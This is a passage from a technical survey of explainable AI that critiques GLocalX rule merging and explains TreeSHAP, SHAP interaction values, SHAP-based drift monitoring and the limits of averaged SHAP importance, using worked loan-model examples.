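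### Accepting a merger, filtering and predicting

To decide whether to keep a merged theory, GLocalX uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between statistical models. Its textbook form is

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

where k measures the model's complexity, n is the number of records and L is the likelihood, meaning how probable the data are under the model. Lower is better. Setzu and colleagues use fidelity as the log-likelihood and the average rule length as the complexity. Setzu's slides also count the number of rules.

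The paper does not state how these two quantities are scaled against each other, and the scaling determines how much fidelity a merger may lose. If we put them straight into the textbook formula with a batch of 128 records, each condition adds a penalty of ln 128, or about 4.9, while a fall in fidelity from 1 to 0 adds only 2. Shortening the average rule by half a condition would then outweigh a total loss of fidelity. With a much larger weight on fidelity, the same test would block nearly every harmful merger.

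The filter has two versions. One keeps a fixed number of the highest-fidelity rules for each outcome. The other discards rules below a chosen percentile of fidelity. The finished summary predicts the output for a record using the most accurate rule that covers it. If no rule covers the record, the summary predicts the most common outcome.

### The loan model

The four local rules in the loan example each cover a different quarter of the applicants. No two overlap, so every pair has a similarity of zero. Merging the two approval rules, "long and salaried" and "short and self-employed", would allow both loan lengths and both kinds of employment. The resulting rule would approve every applicant and be right half the time.

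The published merge procedure prevents this because it joins only rules that cover the same record. GLocalX would place the four rules in one theory unchanged, and the theory would have perfect fidelity. However, the join formula also handles ranges that do not overlap. Setzu, for example, joins the ages 15 to 20 and 25 to 40 into 15 to 40, which fills the gap between them. This case cannot arise under the published procedure, because two rules that cover the same record overlap on every feature that both constrain. An implementation that did use it could produce the false approval rule, and the BIC test might not reject that rule, since it saves two conditions.

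The filter also lowers fidelity here. If it keeps one rule for each outcome, half the applicants match no rule. The default gives them all the same answer, which is right for half of them, so fidelity falls to 75%. Keeping both approval rules and refusing everyone else would give 100% fidelity with the same number of rules, but a filter that selects rules separately for each outcome can't do this. Rule relevance scores don't help, because by symmetry all four rules get the same score.

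### The experiments

Setzu and colleagues tested GLocalX on four datasets about people: Adult (whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year), COMPAS (whether a defendant will reoffend), German credit, and a confidential Italian dataset on tax fraud. They divided each into three parts. The first trained the black box, the second supplied the records for LORE to explain, and the third tested the summary, so their figures measure generalised fidelity. The second part had 6,837 records for Adult, 1,514 for COMPAS, 1,600 for tax fraud and 209 for German credit. They explained eight black boxes in all. On Adult and COMPAS, these were a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with the widest possible margin). On the other two datasets, they explained only a random forest because the other models performed poorly.

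They first varied the filter. Setzu's slides give averages over the eight black boxes:

| Discard rules below this percentile of fidelity | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 83.0% | 31.0 | 5.4 |
| 90th | 84.7% | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| 95th | 84.5% | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 99th | 84.0% | 3.6 | 6.0 |

Cutting the summary from 31 rules to fewer than four did not reduce fidelity on average. Setzu and colleagues attribute this to the batches, because a poor rule can look good on 128 records, remain after merging and then cause errors in the summary. But on tax fraud, fidelity dropped from 87.3% with 16 rules to 80.6% with nine. On German credit, every setting gave the same two rules.

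Local explanations can take a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried random samples of between 1% and 80% of the local rules, drawing ten samples at each size. Fidelity changed little, while the summary grew with the number of rules supplied. On the Adult dataset, 1% is about 68 rules, so an auditor might get a usable summary without explaining thousands of decisions. These runs used a looser filter, at the 50th percentile, which is one reason the summary grew.

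### What merging adds to a pile of rules

The simplest baseline keeps every local rule as a candidate for each prediction. The table compares its fidelity with that of GLocalX and of a GLocalX variant that runs without the original records. The number of rules is in brackets.

| Black box | GLocalX | GLocalX without records | All local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.880 (10) | 0.880 |
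| Adult, random forest | 0.902 (10) | 0.876 (10) | 0.876 |
| Adult, support vector machine | 0.865 (10) | 0.854 (10) | 0.854 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.759 (3) | 0.756 (6) | 0.627 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.862 (6) | 0.658 |
| COMPAS, support vector machine | 0.860 (6) | 0.840 (6) | 0.696 |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 0.854 (26) | 0.848 (26) | 0.794 |
| German credit, random forest | 0.786 (2) | 0.766 (2) | 0.766 |

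GLocalX did better in every row. The largest gain was on the COMPAS random forest, where six rules had a fidelity of 0.870 and the full collection of 1,515 had 0.658. The gains on Adult were between one and three points. The gain on German credit was two points, or about two people in a test set of 89.

The 1,515 explanations are faithful individually but make a poor summary, partly because a LORE rule takes its outcome from the local tree. Guidotti and colleagues found that this tree sometimes disagrees with the black box even about the person being explained. A rule can also cover people far from the neighbourhood in which LORE tested it, and may be wrong about them. When all the rules are used together, any of these mistakes can decide a case.

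Setzu and colleagues conclude that local rules need careful processing before they can serve as a global explanation. The results support that but don't show that merging helps, because GLocalX both merges and filters, while the baseline does neither. The researchers didn't compare GLocalX with the original LORE rules filtered to the same number, without merging. This comparison matters all the more because discarding rules was enough to raise fidelity in the 2019 scoring experiments. The summaries are also small partly because the researchers set the filter so that GLocalX would have fewer rules than its smallest competitor, a decision tree limited to four levels.

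The fidelity figures have no error bars either. GLocalX draws random batches, so two runs on the same local rules can merge different pairs and produce different summaries. An auditor would want to know how much the rules change between runs.

Setzu and colleagues propose that the rules could replace the black box. On tax fraud, this would lower accuracy on the true labels from 90.8% to 82.4%. On COMPAS, the rules were 72.6% accurate, compared with an average of 67.3% for the black boxes they approximated. But another table in the paper lists accuracies of 61.1%, 54.8% and 55.7% for the three COMPAS black boxes, which can't average 67.3%. The Adult results have a similar discrepancy. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the case for replacement is weak.

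### Merging without the original records

An outside auditor may have a set of local explanations but no records to test them on. For this case, Setzu and colleagues estimate the joint distribution of the features with a Gaussian density estimator, which builds a smooth distribution out of bell curves. They draw as many artificial records from this distribution as the explained set contained and run GLocalX as usual.

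The variant still requires a rough estimate of how the features are distributed. Without one, GLocalX can't measure coverage or fidelity, and can safely merge rules only when the merger follows from logic. Checking fidelity on artificial records also requires the black box's outputs for those records. The method therefore suits an auditor who can query a model but can't see private data, and is less useful to someone who has only a list of rules.

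The loss of fidelity was small, averaging 1.6 points and never exceeding 3.2. The variant's summaries are far shorter than the full collection of local rules, but they imitate the black box no better on German credit or the three Adult models, where the two have identical fidelity to three decimal places. Such exact ties could arise if both methods gave nearly everybody the most common output. The paper has no baseline that always predicts that output, so we can't tell from its figures whether this happened.

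### Reading the COMPAS rules

Setzu and colleagues print one complete summary, the six rules for the COMPAS random forest, which lets readers check whether the output makes sense.

| Conditions | Printed outcome |
|---|---|
| 4 or more prior offences, under 45, male | does not reoffend |
| 4 or more prior offences, under 45, male, light charge | does not reoffend |
| Fewer than 4 prior offences, has not reoffended before, 43 or younger, male, light charge | does not reoffend |
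| Past time in prison below 8 | reoffends |
| Fewer than 4 prior offences, past time in prison below 1 | reoffends |
| Fewer than 2 prior offences, past time in prison below 8 | reoffends |

The paper gives no unit for time in prison. As printed, the rules predict that men with many prior offences will not reoffend and that people with almost no record will. Setzu and colleagues describe the first group as young men with a few light crimes and no history of reoffending. That description fits the third rule, but the first rule has no upper limit on offences and no condition on the charge.

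The reported statistics also conflict with the printed outcomes. People covered by the "reoffends" rules averaged 9.89 prior offences, and 74% had reoffended before, compared with 2.75 and 42% for the other group. Yet two of the three "reoffends" rules apply only to people with few prior offences. The third applies to anyone with a short time in prison, and it is hard to see how that group could average nearly ten prior offences.

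The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped the two labels. With the labels switched back, the rules predict reoffending for younger men with at least four prior offences and no reoffending for people with little time in prison. Both predictions fit the statistics. But the third rule would then predict that men with few offences, a light charge and no history of reoffending will reoffend, so a swap fixes most of the conflict but not all of it. The COMPAS data are public, so anyone could test this explanation by counting the prior offences of the people who meet each rule.

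The rule set has other problems, whichever way the labels go. The second rule is a special case of the first, and the last two are special cases of the fourth. The join would reduce each of these pairs to its broader rule, so it is unclear why the narrower ones survived. They may still affect predictions, since a narrow rule with high accuracy can override its broader version. For example, a 30-year-old man with five prior offences and a short time in prison meets the conditions of rules with opposite outcomes, and the more accurate rule decides. A short rule set is easy to use only if readers know which rules take priority, but the paper does not list the accuracy of each rule, so they can't tell what the summary predicts for this man.

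Setzu and colleagues also see signs of racial bias. According to their table, African-Americans make up 70% of the people covered by the "reoffends" rules and 50% of those covered by the others, while the shares for white defendants are 21% and 33%. Their text mistakenly describes the 70% and 50% as the rates at which African-American and white defendants appear as reoffenders. The difference between the groups is still real and worth investigating. None of the six rules mentions race, so an auditor would have to look at whom the rules cover to find the difference.

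### Later ways of combining rules

*Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024) describes CEGA, a method first presented at a conference in 2022. Unlike GLocalX, which needs local explanations that are already rules, CEGA accepts the output of any standard local explainer. It combines many explanations with association rule mining, which looks for items that often occur together, such as products in shopping baskets.

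CEGA also changes the direction of the rules, from discriminative to characteristic. A discriminative rule, the ordinary kind in classification, starts from a person's features and predicts the outcome. A characteristic rule starts from the outcome and describes the features that typically go with it. For example, "applicants with no job are refused" is discriminative, while "applicants who are refused usually have no job" is characteristic. Either can be true when the other is false. If nine in ten refused applicants are unemployed, the characteristic rule holds even if the model approves most unemployed people.

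In the loan example, half of the approved applicants are salaried with long loans, and the other half are self-employed with short loans. Each feature value occurs in exactly half of the approved cases, so none is typical of approval, and the characteristic rule "approved → long and salaried" also holds half the time. A search for strong characteristic rules would find nothing here, even though the discriminative rule "long and salaried → approve" has no exceptions. Characteristic rules suit a reader who wants a profile of the people a model refuses, but are less suitable for an auditor who has to predict the next decision.

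More recent evidence addresses whether merging is necessary. *ExplainReduce* (2025) selects a small subset of the local explanations and leaves each one unchanged, so it is closer to the 2019 scoring method than to GLocalX. In a test on LORE rules, a handful of selected rules matched the full collection's fidelity on new data, and the selection methods did about as well as GLocalX. The researchers draw only a cautious conclusion because LORE's rules were weak predictors to begin with and a few of them were enough to match the whole set. Still, the test gives no evidence that merged rules imitate the black box better than selected ones. Merging may still be worthwhile if it produces rules that cover more people, but testing this would require reporting coverage alongside fidelity.

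## Building a picture of a tree model from Shapley values

In a 2019 preprint, later published as the journal article *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), Lundberg and colleagues compute SHAP values for every prediction in a dataset and then plot, sum or cluster the results. They keep all the local explanations, whereas an auditor who selects or merges local rules ends up with fewer.

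This is practical only if SHAP values are cheap. TreeExplainer, their software, makes them cheap for decision trees and for ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many trees. Each tree asks a series of questions about the input and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. Lundberg and colleagues used gradient-boosted ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, for three medical problems:

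| Data | Size | Features | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health survey with follow-up | 14,407 people | 79 | risk of death |
| Chronic kidney disease study | 3,939 patients | 333 | kidney failure within four years |
| Hospital records | 147,000 procedures | 2,185 | length of the procedure |

### Why the general calculation is exponential

The SHAP formula averages the effect of revealing a feature over every subset of the other features. For one of the 79 features in the mortality data, there are 2<sup>78</sup> such subsets, or about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and each needs its own expected output. Methods that work with any model use only a sample of the subsets, so their estimates are noisy.

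In a tree, the expected output for a given subset of known features is easy to find. We start at the top and follow the applicant's answer whenever a question concerns a known feature. When it concerns an unknown feature, we follow both branches and average the results, weighting each branch by the share of training records that went down it. For T trees with at most L leaves each and M features, doing this separately for every subset takes time proportional to TL2<sup>M</sup>, which is still infeasible for 79 features.

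### Following all the subsets at once

TreeExplainer gets the same answer from a single pass through each tree. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, write the contribution of one leaf in a form that shows why this is possible. Let c be the leaf's output and w the share of training records that end there. If we know only the features in S, the leaf adds this much to the expected output:

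$$v_{\text{leaf}}(S) = w\,c \prod_{i \in S} q_i$$

The multiplier q<sub>i</sub> is zero if the applicant's value of feature i rules out the leaf. Otherwise it is the inverse of the share of records that take the leaf's branch at the splits on feature i. Features that the path never asks about have a multiplier of 1 and drop out. The leaf's contribution to the SHAP value of feature i is then

$$\phi_i^{\text{leaf}} = w\,c\,(q_i - 1) \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{k!\,(m-k-1)!}{m!}\; e_k$$

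where m is the number of different features on the path. For each size k, e<sub>k</sub> adds up the products of the multipliers over all sets of k other features on the path. The Shapley weight depends only on the size of a subset, so there is no need to keep subsets of the same size apart. A path with ten features has 1,024 subsets but only eleven sizes.

The algorithm keeps one running total per size as it moves down the tree. A new feature with multiplier q changes each total once, from e<sub>k</sub> to e<sub>k</sub> + q·e<sub>k-1</sub>. At the leaf, the algorithm reverses this step for each feature in turn to get the totals for the others. If the tree has depth D, each reversal takes about D operations and there are at most D features to remove, so a leaf costs about D² operations. SHAP values also add across trees, which gives a total of

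$$O(TLD^2)$$

An ensemble of 1,000 trees with depth 6 and 64 leaves needs roughly 2.3 million operations per prediction, however many features the dataset has.

Suppose the loan model is a tree that first asks about loan length (A) and then about employment (B). Each leaf holds a quarter of the records. For the salaried applicant who wants a long loan, the contributions are:

| Leaf | Output | q for A | q for B | Added to A | Added to B |
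|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, salaried | +1 | 2 | 2 | +3/8 | +3/8 |
| Long, self-employed | -1 | 2 | 0 | -1/8 | +3/8 |
| Short, salaried | -1 | 0 | 2 | +3/8 | -1/8 |
| Short, self-employed | +1 | 0 | 0 | -1/8 | -1/8 |
| Total | | | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Leaves that the applicant never reaches still affect the Shapley values. For example, the leaf for short loans to salaried people is a refusal. Learning that the loan is long rules out that refusal, so A gets credit.

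### The Saabas shortcut

An older method, named after Ando Saabas, follows only the applicant's path through the tree. It records the average output at each node and credits each change to the feature used in the split that produced it. In the loan tree, the average is 0 at the top, 0 after the split on loan length, and 1 after the split on employment. Saabas's method therefore gives all the credit to employment (B) and none to loan length (A). If the tree split on employment first, A would get all the credit, although the model's decisions would be the same.

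The method amounts to revealing the features in a single order, the order in which the tree splits on them, whereas SHAP averages over all orders and gives each feature one half. Gain, a common global importance score for trees, has a similar problem. It credits each feature with the reduction in error at its splits, so A again gets nothing in this tree.

Saabas values also lack consistency. Suppose the lender changes the model's output to AB + 0.2B, which makes employment matter more. Employment is now informative on its own, so a training algorithm would probably put it at the top of the tree. The averages along the path become 0, 0.2 and 1.2, and the Saabas value of employment falls from 1 to 0.2, while its SHAP value rises from 0.5 to 0.7. An auditor comparing the two versions by Saabas values would conclude that employment had become less important. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*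 notes that gain lacks consistency too.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

TreeExplainer has two versions, which define absence differently. The algorithm described above is the tree-traversal version, usually called path-dependent. It averages over both branches, using counts stored in the tree. The other version, usually called interventional, enforces independence. It fills in the missing features with values from a background record, runs the model on the hybrid, and averages over a set of R background records:

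$$v(S) = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} f\bigl(x_S,\, z^{(r)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here x<sub>S</sub> holds the applicant's known values, and the other values come from background record z<sup>(r)</sup>. The computation time is proportional to TLR, so it grows with the size of the background set.

The two versions agree if the features are independent, as they are in the loan example. Suppose instead that 40% of applicants are salaried people who want long loans, 40% are self-employed people who want short loans, and the other two groups make up 10% each. The model's average output is now 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to divide between the two features for the salaried applicant with the long loan.

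| Version | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Tree traversal, tree asks about A first | 0.5 | -0.1 |
| Tree traversal, tree asks about B first | -0.1 | 0.5 |
| Enforced independence, either tree | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the tree that splits on A first, if we know only that the loan is long, the traversal uses the employment shares among people with long loans and gives an expected output of 0.6. If we know only that the applicant is salaried, it weights the two top branches equally, even though most salaried applicants want long loans, and gives 0. The model treats the two features identically, so the difference comes entirely from the layout of the tree, which partly brings back the Saabas method's dependence on the order of the splits.

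Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, give a more realistic example, in which two trees compute the same function but tree traversal ranks their features differently for a non-negligible share of the data. They work at a financial company and note that US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. If a lender used tree traversal to find those reasons, they could change when the lender rebuilt the model with a different layout, even if its decisions stayed the same. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove that when features are correlated, the traversal values may not approach the values defined by enforced independence, even with unlimited data.

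Enforced independence also has drawbacks. The hybrids may be people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years, and the explanation then depends on how the model treats them. This is acceptable for an auditor who wants to know what the model computes, but less so for a doctor who wants to learn about patients. Small background sets also add sampling error, whose variance falls only in inverse proportion to the number of records. Filom and colleagues note that Lundberg's experiments used just 200 records.

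Analysts may not know which version they are using. Filom and colleagues report that the SHAP software uses enforced independence by default, while Liu and colleagues report that XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular libraries for boosted trees, use tree traversal. Two analysts can therefore publish different SHAP values for the same prediction of the same model.

### Faster and corrected algorithms

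Much of the recent work speeds up tree traversal without changing its answers. Wettenstein and colleagues replace the average over orders with an integral:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 B_i(p)\, dp$$

B<sub>i</sub>(p) is the average effect of revealing feature i when each of the other features is already known with probability p. In the original loan example, revealing A changes the expected output by 1 if we know B and by 0 if we don't, so B<sub>A</sub>(p) = p and the integral is one half, as before. For real trees, Wettenstein and colleagues found that evaluating B<sub>i</sub>(p) at eight fixed values of p gave the integral as accurately as the computer's arithmetic allowed.

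On twelve XGBoost models, this was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the original algorithm on an ordinary processor. For the four small models, with trees of depth 6, it was at most 2.26 times as fast. It also helps with deep trees, where the original algorithm can become unstable. In a test on an image dataset, the original's SHAP values no longer summed properly to the prediction beyond a depth of 32, because it adds and subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel, which causes rounding error. The new code is already part of XGBoost's development version, and the SHAP software calls XGBoost's code for tree traversal on XGBoost models, so many users will get the improvement without doing anything.

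Li, Yu and Low had published an equivalent method for ordinary SHAP values a few months earlier in *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026). Very deep ensembles occur in practice. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) includes tests on text classifiers with trees up to 100 levels deep. The original algorithm took 27 to 1,707 milliseconds per prediction on these classifiers.

Other researchers have made enforced independence faster to compute, which matters more for getting the right answer. The original version compares every explained record with every background record. With the 14,407 people in the mortality data and 1,000 background records, it makes about 14.4 million comparisons per tree. Liu and colleagues' FastPD first stores the information it needs from the background records in the tree and then looks it up for each person, so it handles 15,407 records in total. But the stored information grows exponentially with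 depth and with the number of features in a tree, which restricts the method to moderately deep trees. Nadel and Wettenstein's *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) covers both definitions of absence with one fast algorithm, though Wettenstein and colleagues concede that its preparation step is also exponential in depth.

*qshap* (2026) uses Shapley's rule to divide a global quantity, R², among the features. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. In CatBoost, another boosting library, all splits at the same level of a tree use the same test, so records that reach the same leaf need only one shared calculation. The decomposition there took less time than training the model.

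### Summary plots and dependence plots

The usual global summary of feature importance is a bar chart with one number per feature. With SHAP values, that number is typically the average absolute value of the feature's attributions. (The next section covers whether this average is a sound measure of importance.) The bar doesn't show how the effect is distributed. For example, a feature that changes everyone's score by 0.03 gets the same bar as one that changes the scores of 1% of people by 3 and has no effect on the rest.

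A summary plot replaces each bar with a row of dots, one per person. The horizontal position of a dot is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. In the mortality model, many rows had long tails on the right because unusual measurements greatly increased the predicted risk of a few people. A bar chart would have made these measurements look unimportant. The tails on the left were much shorter. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that there are many ways to die early from abnormal measurements, but few ways to live unusually long. This conclusion describes the model's predictions and doesn't show that correcting a measurement would lengthen anybody's life.

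A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Dots for people with the same value can appear at different heights, and this vertical spread suggests an interaction with another feature. Colouring the dots by a second feature can reveal which one. For systolic blood pressure in the mortality model, it was age, and high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Partial dependence plots, an older tool, don't show this spread because they plot only the model's average output at each value of the feature.

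In the loan example, the partial dependence plot for loan length is a flat line at zero, because long and short loans have the same average output. The SHAP dependence plot has dots at both +½ and -½ for each loan length. If we colour them by employment, we can read off the whole model.

Under tree traversal, though, vertical spread does not prove that features interact. For example, the model A + B has no interaction. But if its tree splits on A first, then for the correlated applicants described earlier, the SHAP value of being salaried is 0.7 for people who want long loans and 1.3 for people who want short ones. Enforcing independence gives 1 for both groups. An analyst who sees spread in a traversal-based plot should therefore recompute the plot with background data before reporting an interaction.

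### Separating interactions from main effects

To measure interactions directly, Lundberg and colleagues split each SHAP value into a main effect and a share for every other feature. The interaction value of features i and j is

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-2)!}{2\,(|F|-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the effect of revealing both features minus the effects of revealing each one separately. Each feature gets half of the interaction, which explains the 2 in the denominator. Whatever remains of the SHAP value is the main effect:

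$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}$$

TreeExplainer computes these values by explaining the prediction twice for each feature j, once with j always known and once with j always unknown. The interaction value between features i and j is half the difference between the two SHAP values of i. With M features, this takes about M times as much computation as ordinary SHAP values. Wettenstein and colleagues' newer method computed pairwise interactions 3.8 to 58 times as fast on an ordinary processor, but on graphics processors it was slower than the existing code for three of eleven models.

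For the approved loan applicant, both main effects are zero and the two interaction values are one half each, so we can see the interaction that ordinary SHAP values don't show.

In the mortality model, the most striking interaction was between age and sex. The model gave men a higher risk than women throughout, so a plot of SHAP values for sex mostly shows that constant difference. The interaction values show that the gap was widest at about age 60 and then narrowed. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that this is because men die of heart disease at a higher rate than women at around that age. In the kidney model, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more if the patient also had high blood urea nitrogen (a waste product the kidneys normally remove). The researchers see this as support for the idea that inflammation speeds up the decline of failing kidneys, although an association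 in a predictive model is only a reason to investigate further.

Pairwise interactions are not always enough to describe a model. Suppose that the lender also records whether the applicant has a guarantor, C = +1 or -1 with equal frequency, and that the output is A × B × C. For an applicant with +1 on all three, each SHAP value is 1/3 and each of the six interaction values is 1/4. The main effect of each feature is therefore 1/3 - 1/4 - 1/4, or -1/6, even though no feature in this model has any effect by itself. The formula has no term for three-way interactions, so the discrepancy appears in the main effects.

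Liu and colleagues avoid this by estimating a separate term for each combination of features. In one of their examples, the average output is 5, one feature adds 5 by itself, another subtracts 2, and the combination adds 4, for a prediction of 12. The SHAP values are 7 and 0. The second feature would therefore seem irrelevant to a reader, although it lowers the prediction by itself and raises it in combination with the first. The separate terms show both effects. However, twenty features have over a million combinations, so a reader needs a way to choose which terms to examine.

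### Monitoring a model after deployment

A model can get worse after deployment because the data change. Hospitals usually watch the model's average error, which may hide a problem that affects one feature. Lundberg and colleagues instead use Shapley values to divide each prediction's loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, among the features. A feature with a negative value made the prediction more accurate, and one with a positive value made it less accurate.

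They trained a model on the earlier hospital procedures, ran it on later ones, and deliberately introduced a fault by swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The overall error did not visibly change. But the loss values for the feature recording one of the rooms shifted sharply, showing that the feature had gone from helping the predictions to harming them.

The same plots revealed two problems that the researchers had not planted. The loss values for general anaesthesia spiked temporarily, which the researchers traced to previously unnoticed data corruption. Those for a heart procedure, atrial fibrillation ablation, drifted slowly because the length of the procedure had changed. Detecting the planted fault shows that the method can find a known kind of error, but finding the other two is stronger evidence that it is useful. These examples don't show how often such plots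 would raise false alarms in a hospital that had to watch 2,185 of them.

Interactions can also make the fault harder to locate. Suppose the salaried applicant with the long loan repays, which we record as +1, and the loss is the squared error. The expected loss is 2 before we know anything and 0 once we know both facts, so A and B each get -1. Now suppose a clerk wrongly records the applicant as self-employed. The model refuses the loan, the loss is 4, and A and B each get +1. Only the employment record is wrong, but loan length gets an equally strong warning.

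### Clustering people by their explanations

Ordinary clustering groups people with similar measurements, but the result depends on how we compare different units, such as whether a ten-year difference in age counts for more than a ten-point difference in blood pressure. Clustering people by their SHAP values avoids this choice because the values are all in the units of the model's output. Features that the model ignores also have no influence on the groups. Lundberg and colleagues call this supervised clustering because the model's predictions determine which differences matter.

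Clustering the people in the mortality study by their SHAP values revealed groups who shared risk factors. This method puts two people with the same predicted risk in different groups if one is at risk because of age and the other because of an abnormal blood test. For the kidney study, a map plotted the SHAP values of patients' visits along the two directions in which the values varied most. The map separated two major sources of risk, high blood creatinine and high urine protein.

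People in the same group have similar attributions, but the model may have reached their predictions in different ways. In the loan example, the two kinds of approved applicant have the same SHAP values and the same interaction values. Clustering would put them in one group, although describing them takes two different rules. A cautious analyst would therefore look at each group's original features before naming it.

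### Does the picture stay faithful?

Lundberg and colleagues say that combining local explanations lets them represent global structure "while retaining local faithfulness to the original model". This is true in the sense that they don't alter the explanations. A summary plot contains only values that TreeExplainer computed for actual people, whereas GLocalX can create a false rule by joining two true ones.

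The plots lose some information. A summary plot arranges the roughly 1.1 million SHAP values from the mortality data by feature, so readers can't see which dots belong to the same person. They also can't check that a person's values sum to the prediction, or see whether a large value for one feature always accompanies a large value for another.

A more serious limitation is that the reader has to generalise from the plots. A GLocalX rule set predicts the black box's decision for a new applicant, and we can measure how often those predictions are wrong. The plots make no predictions, so their generalised fidelity is undefined. TreeExplainer can explain a new applicant, but only by running the model that the summary is meant to describe.

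We could turn the plots into a predictor by drawing an average curve through each dependence plot and adding the curves to the base value. For the loan model, both curves are flat at zero, so the predictor would give every applicant a score of 0. If the dots are coloured by the other feature, a reader can predict every decision from the same plots. This no longer works when the guarantor is added. Among people with long loans and salaried jobs, the SHAP value of loan length is then +1/3 for half and -1/3 for the other half. All the local values are correct, but the reader would have to separate the dots by a third feature to see the pattern, and the plot doesn't show which one.

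## What an average of local attributions does and does not show

Even a summary plot is a lot to read when a model has 79 features, so analysts often fall back on the bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values:

$$I_i = E\,\bigl|\phi_i(X)\bigr|$$

The average is over the people in the dataset. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) gives the mean squared SHAP value as the other common choice. The length of a feature's bar alone does not show whether the model needs the feature, though readers tend to assume that it needs features with long bars and that they can ignore those with short ones.

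### Signed, absolute and rank-based averages

Taking absolute values hides whether a feature raised or lowered the output, so a signed mean might seem more informative. In fact, the signed mean of a feature's SHAP values is always zero if we enforce independence and use the explained people as the background records. Write w(S) for the average of v(S) over the dataset. This is the average output for hybrids that take the features in S from one randomly chosen person and the remaining features from another. Swapping the two people changes nothing, so

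$$w(S) = w(F \setminus S)$$

The Shapley calculation includes one step that reveals feature i when we know S, and another that reveals it when we know every feature outside S except i. By the equation above, the two steps change the average output by equal and opposite amounts. They also have the same Shapley weight, so they cancel for every feature of every model.

Tree traversal breaks the symmetry, but the result isn't useful either. Most of the correlated applicants from the previous section are either salaried with long loans or self-employed with short ones. If the tree splits on loan length first, the signed means are +0.3 for loan length and -0.3 for employment. If it splits on employment first, the two values are swapped.

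A rank-based average measures how often a feature is among the top few for a person. It doesn't use the size of the attributions, so a few extreme values can't dominate it, but it also counts a feature that narrowly makes the top few the same as one that determines the prediction.

### Two models with the same bars

Suppose a second lender scores applicants with (A + B)/2. A long loan adds half a point and a short one subtracts half a point, whatever the applicant's job. This model has no interaction, while the original loan model, A times B, has only interaction. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the two models compare as follows.

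| | A × B | (A + B)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of A | AB/2 | A/2 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mean squared value | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Effect of switching from a short to a long loan | +2 if salaried, -2 if self-employed | +1 for everyone |
| Mean squared error of the best guess without A | 1 | 1/4 |

The same figures apply to B, so the two bar charts are identical. No other statistic computed from one feature's SHAP values would distinguish the models, because in both of them half of the applicants get +½ and the other half get -½. The models differ in which applicants get which value, and pooling the values discards that information. Advice to ask for a longer loan would be right for all of the second lender's applicants but wrong for half of the first lender's.

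The last row of the table shows that equal bars don't mean equal dependence. Without loan length, the best guess for the first model's output is 0 for everybody, but we can still estimate the second model's score well from employment. The gap widens with more features. In a model that multiplies ten features, each bar is only 0.1, but losing any one of the ten makes the output completely unpredictable.

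A SHAP value combines a feature's main effect with its interactions, and these can also cancel before we take the average. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) points out that the absolute value applies only to the total, and gives the example of a model of the form A + B + 2AB. With the loan features, the SHAP value of A is A + AB, which is zero for every self-employed applicant. Yet switching a self-employed applicant from a short to a long loan lowers the score from 0 to -2.

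The same work suggests taking the absolute value of each component separately. This would distinguish the two lenders, since the first would get one bar for the interaction and the second two bars for main effects. The chart would be longer, as it is with the separate terms of Liu and colleagues. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) uses the term "aggregation bias" for the general problem of interactions making a global summary unrepresentative of many individual cases.

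### When a short bar is safe to ignore

In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found that a model can depend on a feature even when the feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point. Their main example is a function of two features whose data lie on a ring. One feature has a SHAP value of zero everywhere on the ring, although the function clearly varies with it.

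A smaller example works by hand. A lender offers short, medium and long loans and records income as low, middle or high. Only four kinds of applicant exist, in equal numbers: middle-income people who want short or long loans, and low- and high-income people who want medium ones. The model's scores are:

| Income | Short loan | Medium loan | Long loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +3 (no such applicants) | 0 | -3 (no such applicants) |
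| Middle | -1 | 0 (no such applicants) | +1 |
| High | +3 (no such applicants) | 0 | -3 (no such applicants) |

The explanation for a middle-income applicant who wants a long loan starts from the base value of 0. If we reveal loan length first, enforcing independence means that we draw the income from the whole population, half of whom have a middle income. The expected score falls to -1 because of the two scores of -3. If we reveal income first, the expected score stays at 0, and revealing loan length then raises it to +1. Loan length therefore gets -1 in one order and +1 in the other, which average to zero. The other three kinds of applicant also get zero for loan length.

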